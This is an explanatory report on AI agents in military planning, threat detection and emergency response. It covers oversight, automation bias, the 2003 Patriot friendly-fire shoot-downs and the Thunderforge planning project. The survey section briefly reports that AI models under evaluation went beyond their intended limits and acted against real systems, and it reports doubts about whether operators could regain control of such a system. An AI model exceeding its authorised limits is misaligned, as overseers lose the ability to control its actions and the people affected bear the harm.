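# AI agents in defence, threat detection and crisis response: benefits and oversight

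## What AI agents are and why they are proposed for defence and emergencies

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and write language. Ordinary software around the model lets it search databases, run programs or send instructions to other machines. Armed forces, cyber defenders and emergency services are buying or testing agents for work in which minutes matter and information arrives faster than staff can read it. In June 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense launched Agent Network, a system of agents meant to scan intelligence and operational data and present commanders with options.

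*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short review for a Pentagon information centre, lists speed and scale as the advantages of AI agents, and operational control and ethical governance as the difficulties. Both the advantages and the difficulties arise because an agent works out its own steps, so it needs fewer instructions but its supervisor knows less in advance about what it will do.

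### What counts as an agent

The term "AI agent" has no sharp boundary. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat agency as a matter of degree. (Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission.) On their account, a system shows agency when it pursues assigned goals without step-by-step instructions, acts on its surroundings without a person carrying out each act, and adapts to unforeseen circumstances.

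A simple chatbot answers a message and stops. If someone asks which roads a flood has closed, it writes a reply, and the reader decides what to do with it. The same model becomes an agent when it has access to road sensors and a mapping program, and an instruction to keep the list of closures current. Many commercial chatbots now have such tools, so how much a system can do between one human message and the next matters more than how the product is labelled.

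AI agents differ from fixed automatic rules, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords or sounding an alarm above a set temperature. These rules can be very fast and can have serious consequences, but an engineer can read them and list the conditions under which they fire. An agent chooses its steps while it runs, so nobody can list them all beforehand.

Under Pentagon policy, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can pick out and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition depends on what the machine does, not what software it runs, so an air defence battery in automatic mode can meet it by following fixed rules, without an AI agent. An agent that drafts a supply plan is not a weapon. An agent that proposes targets for people to strike is a harder case, because it does not fire a weapon but does influence who is hit.

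### The parts of an agent, and a request step by step

Richard and colleagues describe a generic agent design, which real military systems may or may not follow. The model interprets the situation, reasons about it and selects the next action. A control loop, also called an orchestrator, calls the model repeatedly and divides the task into parts. Memory holds notes from the current session, information kept from earlier sessions, and documents the system can look up. The tools may include sensors, databases, outside services and connected command systems. Subagents are additional instances of the system that handle parts of the task. An operator interface lets a person set a goal, receive recommendations and intervene.

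The language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software then runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next input.

One of the paper's scenarios concerns an agent that maintains a common operating picture, the shared map of who and what is where, for a group of warships. Suppose the officer on watch asks it to identify an unknown vessel. The work might go like this:

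1. The interface passes the request to the control loop, which sends it to the model together with a list of available tools and the notes from the previous watch.
2. The model requests the surface radar's track of the vessel. The software runs the query and returns a position, course and speed.
3. The track does not settle the vessel's identity, so the model asks for airborne surveillance images and for reports from an allied network.
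4. The images and the reports disagree. The control loop gives a subagent the narrower job of comparing the vessel's route with past traffic, and the subagent returns a short written summary.
5. The model drafts an answer: probably a fishing boat, with one conflicting report, and a suggestion to send a helicopter for a closer look.
6. The officer accepts or rejects the suggestion, and the memory keeps the result for the next watch.

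Testers call the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate results a trajectory. Even in this short one, a mistake could go unnoticed at several points. At step 3 the model chose which sources to consult, and the officer may never learn which ones it skipped. If the summary at step 4 leaves out a doubt, every later step relies on a guess as if it were fact. A wrong identification at step 6 goes into memory and is passed on to the next officer. Richard and colleagues list seven such properties of agents that strain established testing methods.

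METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

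The tasks are largely software work, and a 50 per cent success rate would be too low for an air defence crew or an ambulance dispatcher. Models also perform worse where no automatic check exists. As Newsroom America also reports, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

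### Four functions a machine can take over

Well before language models, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a way to decide which parts of a job to automate, and how far. It distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the degree of automation separately for each. For example, a system might gather data without human help but leave every decision to its operator.

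| Function | What the machine takes over | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Watching sensors, finding and querying sources | Wildfire cameras; images of a disaster area |
| Analysing information | Sorting, combining and interpreting what has come in | Cyber alerts; maps of damage |
| Choosing an action | Proposing, ranking or selecting a response | Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project; Agent Network; relief planning |
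| Carrying out the action | Executing the response | Patriot air defence missiles in automatic mode; isolating a computer during an attack; changes to the US Army's own networks |

Most systems span several rows of the table. Patriot in automatic mode covers all four. It is an older rule-based system, not an agent in the present sense, but it is included because crews have had to supervise it at speed in war. Software on emergency phone lines can fit almost any row, depending on whether it transcribes a call, suggests a priority or talks to the caller directly.

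Agents make the four functions harder to separate. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which selects its own sources already has a part in the decision, because it determines what information the commander has to reason with. An official can therefore say truthfully that a system "only gathers information" and still understate its influence. Parasuraman and colleagues had already noted that automation in general changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The analyst who used to search for reports now checks a machine's selection of them, which is a different skill that the organisation has to teach.

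### Human oversight and its weak points

People commonly supervise how a system chooses and carries out actions in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervisor stops it. These are neighbouring steps on the ten-step scale of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues adapted from earlier work. At step five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the person agrees. At step six, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the machine carries it out.

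If the supervisor does nothing because they are overloaded, distracted or cut off, an in-the-loop system stops, while an on-the-loop system proceeds. Designers therefore have to consider whether a missed response or a wrong one would do more damage, and whether anyone has time to make a judgement. Waiting for approval may leave no defence against an incoming missile, but there is little reason to skip approval for a relief plan that will take a day to carry out.

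Neither arrangement guarantees a real check, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance that leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. They list workload and the machine's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less attentive. After weeks of correct outputs, the supervisor has little reason to keep looking, so a rare error may come when attention is lowest and be approved without any evaluation.

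The same paper describes the opposite failure, disuse, in which people neglect a system that could have helped them. False alarms are a common cause. A false positive is an alarm or identification where there is no threat, and a false negative is a real threat that the system misses. Making a given detector more sensitive generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The consequences differ from case to case. In air defence, a false positive can lead to the death of a friendly pilot, while a false negative can let a missile through.

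The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the things a detector examines. Suppose a network records 10,000 events in a day, and ten of them belong to real attacks. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the harmless events raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine are real. Staff who find that eleven in twelve alarms are false will soon give the real ones less attention too, and they will stop using the detector even though its error rate looks respectable.

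An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence, or its readiness to act, matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent labels a hundred vessels as hostile, each with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety of them should prove to be hostile. A supervisor can then spend scarce time on the cases where the agent is less confident. If the system is poorly calibrated, it may be most confident about its worst errors, and a supervisor who checks only the low-confidence cases would miss them.

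Operators' trust also needs to be calibrated. Richard and colleagues' criteria for effective command and control include that operators rely on a system as much as its actual performance warrants and remain able to override it. They add that such reliance requires a defined baseline of performance. An agent that accumulates memory can drift from its baseline even if no one has installed an update.

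### Five claimed advantages, and how to test them

Supporters of agents make at least five claims: that agents are faster than people, handle more data, do not tire, behave more consistently, and keep people out of danger. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. Each claim also needs to be tested against the right alternative, because an agent that outperforms an unaided analyst may add nothing for an analyst who has a good search tool. A fair trial would compare trained staff working alone, with simpler software, and with the agent, all on the same workload.

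Military thinkers have long valued speed. The US Air Force officer John Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argued that whoever completes the cycle faster than the opponent gains an advantage. To show that an agent provides this advantage, a trial would have to measure the time from the first sign of a threat to a correct and completed response, and show that the group using the agent made no more errors than the other groups. The measured time should include the human check, because a plan produced in two minutes may take an hour to verify. The trial should also record how much time the supervisor had to stop a wrong action. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents delegate to other agents, a failure takes less time to affect the commander's picture of the situation.

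The claim about volume is that an agent can read all the data, while a team of people must sample it. This can be tested by measuring the share of real threats each group finds in the full data stream, with alarms limited to the number its staff can investigate. The number of documents or images processed is not an adequate substitute. The share is hard to establish because a threat that all three groups missed appears in nobody's results. Testers can plant known cases in the data or wait for later events to show which threats were present. Keyword filters and conventional image classifiers also process all the data, usually at lower cost, so they are serious competitors to agents on this point.

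Software does not tire during a long night watch, but this favours automation in general, including devices as simple as smoke detectors, more than it favours agents. A useful trial would compare the agent with a properly rostered team that has handovers, since beating one exhausted person proves little. It would measure performance hour by hour across whole shifts, including the hours before dawn, and run long enough to detect the agent's own form of decline. For example, an agent that carries its memory from one watch to the next may pass on useful context, or may pass on an early mistake for days. Unless the agent works alone, fatigue can also still affect the person supervising it.

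Of the claims made for agents, consistency fits them least well. Unlike a fixed rule, an agent may give different answers to the same input. Richard and colleagues explain that variation accumulates over the course of a task because each step feeds the next, so identical starting inputs can lead to substantially different results. As a simplified example, if each step of a twenty-step task has a 98 per cent chance of going right, the steps are independent and nothing corrects an error, the whole task goes right about 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20). Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but they can also build on them.

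The way to test an agent's consistency is to give the same cases many times to the agent and to several trained people, then compare how much their answers vary and how accurate they are. People's answers also vary, sometimes a great deal, so the agent could still do better. But uniform behaviour carries a risk, because a faulty agent used in ten command posts might make the same mistake in all of them on the same night, which ten crews with different habits would rarely do.

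The last claim, that agents keep people out of danger, applies most directly to machines that enter a minefield or a burning building in someone's place. Much of this benefit comes from the robot or drone itself, which a person could often steer from a distance, so the right comparison is with remotely controlled equipment. An agent that runs on a headquarters computer helps indirectly, since an earlier warning or a shorter search might reduce the time that crews spend exposed. A trial would need to count deaths, injuries and hours of exposure per completed mission among bystanders and friendly forces as well as operators, because a system could protect its crew by moving the risk to people on the ground without reducing the overall danger.

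### What practitioners expect

There is more evidence about what national security professionals expect from AI than about how agents perform in such trials. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed these professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed responses. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served or were serving in the US government, for a median of ten years. Most filled in a questionnaire online, and 16 answered in an interview.

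When asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 78 per cent of respondents chose cybersecurity and defence capabilities, and 73 per cent chose intelligence analysis and early warning. Scientific and military innovation was third at 34 per cent. Only 2 per cent saw no significant opportunity for the US military. Written answers repeatedly mentioned the volume of data, with one respondent writing, "An analyst today drowns in volume."

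When asked about gaps in the defence against AI-driven threats, 59 per cent of respondents named speed of response, more than named any other gap. But their highest-ranked concern about the military use of AI was that it would accelerate decision cycles beyond what human command can handle, which 62 per cent placed among their top three. Together, these answers suggest that respondents expect to need faster systems but doubt that their organisations can keep control of them.

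They were similarly cautious about which kind of AI to develop first. Only 10 per cent would prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which fairly describes the more ambitious agents. General-purpose systems without high autonomy were the priority for 28 per cent, and the same share chose highly autonomous systems that are not general-purpose.

Some questions went only to people with relevant expertise. In the cybersecurity part, which 42 respondents answered, 88 per cent expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains in defence, while 57 per cent thought it would tilt the balance towards attackers. Only 28 per cent were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and nobody was highly confident; 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation. In the nuclear weapons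 part, which also had 42 respondents, 62 per cent put automation bias under time pressure among the three greatest AI-related risks. One respondent objected that language models do not answer from evidence, "so you have to check EVERYTHING they put out". If that is right, checking would take up much of the time that AI is supposed to save in a crisis.

These percentages describe the respondents and cannot be generalised to the profession. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, recruiting through the institute's own contacts probably favoured people who already consider AI an important policy issue. Of the participants, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States. Every participant saw the answer options in the same order, which may have helped those near the top. In the groups of 42, one person accounts for more than two percentage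 points. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 42 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

The survey closed on 15 July 2026. Days later, OpenAI and Anthropic, and then the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed incidents in which AI models under evaluation had gone beyond their intended limits and acted against real systems. Respondents had not read these disclosures when they answered the questions about regaining control.

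## Automatic air defence: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Long before AI agents existed, air defence crews were supervising machines that act faster than people can deliberate. The best-documented case is Patriot, a US Army system of radars, computers and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot ran on fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but its crews, much like an agent's supervisor, had to decide quickly and on partial information whether to accept a machine's judgement.

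### How Patriot classified and fired

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) describe a station crew of three: an officer and an assistant who work with the automated system, and a communications operator. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

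The radar follows each object as a "track", and the computer classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar emissions). The classification is based on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery transmits a query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A missing reply counts towards a hostile classification, even though the object may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

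The next step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the operator can still abort the missile in flight. John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot operates in lower and more cluttered airspace, where classification mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. Practice changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews first used Patriot against ballistic missiles. Those engagements were too complex and too short for a person to take part in every step.

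In 2003 Patriot's task was again to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed the pilot and the navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

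Patriot misclassified the Tornado because its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Engineers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

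The board put the decision time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. The two figures may measure different intervals, but neither leaves much time to consult over a relayed radio link. Even a short delay might have saved the aircraft, because the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

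A separate investigation by US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the British account, the crew decided to fire. Their approval gave little protection because they had almost no information except the classification they were supposed to check.

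### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired. Units left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. No missile was then supposed to launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready", but this improvised safeguard failed on 2 April.

The sequence began with a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate these "ghost tracks". When one appeared, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley's reconstruction, the director only wanted to prepare. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so readying the launchers removed the last barrier to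 firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile but detected a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its own report, which attributed the loss to operators at two batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

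In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The US Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and identified three shortfalls. First, Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air defence systems did not share enough data to give a battery a reliable picture of its surroundings. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

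These figures show how accurate the classification needed to be. Suppose the system misreads one friendly flight in 1,000 as a threat and detects all nine real missiles. It then raises 41 false alarms (41,000 ÷ 1,000) and nine correct ones, so about four alarms in five are false. The table also gives the results for two lower error rates.

| Friendly flights misread | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
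|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,600 | about 9 | 9 | about 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

The last row matches the two shoot-downs. At that rate, the system fires on only one friendly flight in 20,500, yet two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft. Patriots probably misread friendly aircraft more often than they shot them down. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near the radars.

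The calculation is heavily simplified. The error rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption. Each flight counts as one opportunity for error, but 60 Patriot units were monitoring the sky. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three false alarms. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, although one dead transponder or one pair of badly placed radars can cause the same error repeatedly. A monthly average also doesn't show that an alarm is much more likely to be real during the minutes when missiles are arriving.

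### Why supervision failed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air defence chief, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant at the right moment when its work consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts this can be done reliably. Once a machine takes over the routine work, its operators have less to do but more indicators to watch, and long periods without an error make them complacent. They also lose track of what the system is doing, and when something abnormal happens they must work out the situation before they can correct it.

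The software adds to the difficulty because it is "brittle", Hawley's term for rules that handle standard situations well and ambiguous ones badly. Operators are therefore left with the hardest cases, which routine work does not prepare them for. Army training did not prepare them either. It emphasised rote drills and, as Hawley reported in 2007, left out the finding from pre-war operational tests that Patriot could misclassify tracks. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the formal rules about human control.

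*Machine Failing* places less weight on the crews, arguing that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system, and that the deeper cause was procurement. The Army and Patriot's main contractor, Raytheon, left most user evaluation until the design was nearly finished, when changes were difficult and expensive. The two incidents support different sides of this disagreement. More training would not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado the radio links or IFF codes it lacked. In the other incident, however, a tactical director who better understood the operating modes could have foreseen what the order to ready the launchers would do.

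Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. Incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias ranked second to last, at 3.0. These are the opinions of a small group, and people have difficulty noticing their own uncritical trust in automation. The researchers had the impression that soldiers who knew the system best were more worried about automation bias, but the groups were too small to test this.

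### When there is no time to ask

The case for automatic fire is strong when the threat is a ballistic missile. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. Failing to stop a missile can kill far more people than the mistaken shoot-downs of 2003 did. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software contributed to its failure to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

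Patriot's 2003 record has limits as evidence. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that Patriot had faced slower, easier targets than Scuds and could not deal with low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles. The board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but argued that they were still fairly demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

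After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, prohibited them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so in Hawley's judgement the order "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large salvo of missiles requires nearly autonomous defence, because operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed.

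This argument does not justify the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles that the Tornado met, which had little to do with ballistic missiles. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not solve the problem either, because the system classified the ghost track on 2 April as a ballistic missile. A better approach is for commanders to allow automatic fire when they expect a salvo and friendly aircraft are out of the area, and to require human approval when many are nearby. Commanders would then need warning of an attack early enough to switch modes, and every operator would need to know which mode was in force.

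### What changed afterwards

The Army stopped putting launchers on standby and instead used a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It also tried a larger command team at battalion level, so that two people in a van no longer made the decision alone. Instructors began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

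Training improved less than the equipment. Hawley reported that friendly-fire errors and the conditions behind them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened its training, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Giving people more control does not end friendly fire either. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. The investigation blamed poor integrated training and weak backup among the crew, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also describes a long pattern of failed equipment. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait;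 Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six aircrew survived. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, was believed to be responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Such cases support the US research organisation CNA (2018), which questioned the widespread belief that human control of the trigger removes the risks of autonomy.

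### What carries over to learning systems

The base-rate arithmetic applies to any detector. A learned classifier that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat would still have raised about four false alarms in the 2003 campaign. Like the Patriot, AI agents are difficult to supervise, and ambiguous orders to them can be dangerous. The order "Bring your launchers to ready" had an effect on the machine that the person who gave it did not intend. Such misunderstandings are more likely with agents because they accept instructions in ordinary language, so the system should display what it is about to do before it carries out a consequential order.

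Errors in a learned classifier are harder to diagnose and correct. The British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. A learned classifier has no such list of criteria, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Investigators may be able to reproduce an error without finding a rule to correct, and retraining the system may change its behaviour in other situations. However, a learning system might combine more clues than Patriot's rigid criteria did, such as an aircraft's route and expected return time. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Tornado case to argue that shifting decisions to machines could reduce human error but also introduce new kinds of mistake. The events of 2003 cannot show which effect would be larger.

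An agent that consults several sources in turn could easily use up the seconds available for stopping a missile, so it might be more useful earlier. Several causes of the Tornado's loss were in place before the Patriot crew saw any symbol on the screen. The battery lacked its IFF codes and communications equipment, and planners had set the aircraft's return route without considering where the batteries were. Software that checked such details while people still had hours to correct them would not need the authority to fire.

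## Military planning: Thunderforge and simulated crises

Officers planning a campaign have weeks or months to catch a machine's mistakes, while a Patriot crew had seconds. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, announced Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into this slower work. It aims to help headquarters staffs draft war plans, find weaknesses in them and test alternatives much faster than they do now. Its value depends on how much time the agents save and whether their advice is sound when the opponent has nuclear weapons.

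### How the agents criticise a plan

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, leads Thunderforge. Microsoft supplies language models, and the defence manufacturer Anduril contributes Lattice, its data-sharing and modelling software. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that the first tools were to go to Indo-Pacific Command, which prepares for a possible war with China, and to European Command. The Defense Innovation Unit did not disclose the contract's value, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025).

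Military planners need to know which units are ready, what load a bridge can carry, how fast a port can unload and how much ammunition is left. According to Breaking Defense, this information is scattered across ageing, incompatible computer systems, so officers spend hundreds of hours collecting it before they can analyse it.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a design with three layers. In the top layer, a planner types a question in ordinary language. In the middle layer, agents turn the question into requests to other software and combine the replies. The bottom layer consists of conventional simulations, which the military built and validated before language models existed. One of the first that Scale AI connected is SAFE-SiM, a program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that models a campaign from the seabed to space, faster than real time. Today most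 such simulations need a specialist to run them and can take days. Scale AI reports that rigorous modelling is often the first step staffs abandon in a crisis.

The agents are also supposed to find fault. IEEE Spectrum, in an article that beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* excerpts, described several agents that criticise a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains, run their analyses in parallel and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. Suppose a draft plan moves two brigades to an island by sea within ten days. The work might go like this:

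1. One agent compares the plan with port and fuel data, a second looks for stretches of the route without air cover, and a third checks which communications links the plan depends on.
2. The first agent finds that the port can unload only one brigade in ten days. It asks a simulation what happens if the second brigade arrives a week late.
3. Another agent reads the result, changes some assumptions, such as damage to the port or the loss of a ship, and starts further runs.
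4. The planners receive a list of weaknesses and some alternative plans, and decide what to change.

Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge at DIU, acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that language models sometimes produce false statements that sound confident. A model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through the middle of Australia. Ordinary mapping software would catch that error, but a plan that counts the same tanker aircraft twice looks just as convincing, and its error is much harder to spot. Using several agents helps if they consult different data or simulations, but agents built on the same language model may all miss the same flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

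### From a tabletop exercise to two commands

Indo-Pacific Command first tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. This was probably the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy and subordinate commands earn certification as ready for combat. Shortly beforehand, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quoted Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements, calling language models "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare". He said that staff had used commercially available reasoning models in an earlier round, and that the next would add Thunderforge's simulations and its assessment of courses of action (alternative ways of carrying out a mission).

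Neither article reports how the software performed. They give no planning times, error counts or comparison with a staff that worked without it. After the exercise, IEEE Spectrum described the project as still in its early stages.

In January 2026 Scale AI reported that testing was under way at both commands. By the autumn it was promoting an eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, with what it called real-world results from the two commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October news item about the eBook, describes agents as in use across both commands through Thunderforge. It attributes the 36 per cent figure to independent tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". In those tests, planning teams finished faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

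A comparison with control groups is the right kind of evidence, and the result is plausible, but the eBook's title overstates it. According to the news item, the teams were 36 per cent faster at *mission analysis*, an early step in which staff work out what their orders require, what they know and what limits them. If this step takes a fifth of the total planning time and nothing else changes, the whole process becomes about 7 per cent shorter. The value of the result also depends on how many planners took part and whether the control groups had an ordinary chatbot or search tool, which the advertising does not report.

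Thunderforge is one of several such efforts. The Pentagon has since launched Agent Network, which also covers finding targets. The Army took an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

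### Are military staffs too slow?

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) makes the fullest argument for rebuilding headquarters around agents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the report as *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded it, and Strohmeyer is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare.

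Most Western headquarters still divide their work as Napoleon's did, with separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and plans. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that this structure has become too slow. Each new task produces another subordinate process, so staffs grow and spend more of their effort coordinating with one another. Decisions pile up waiting for the commander. The volume of data has also increased, and a plan must now combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, often with allies. A large headquarters is also a target, since Chinese doctrine calls for paralysing an opponent's command system at the start of a war.

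Their remedy is a much smaller staff supported by agents, in one of three forms. The forms are named after ideas from sociology and differ in practice by where people stand in relation to the agents. To compare them, the team loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, history and sociology into a Scale AI platform. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how each staff would cope with three Chinese campaigns, and had the models score the results.

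| Staff model | How people and agents divide the work | Blockade | Missile and air strikes | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each section has its own agent, and officers review what it produces | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 |
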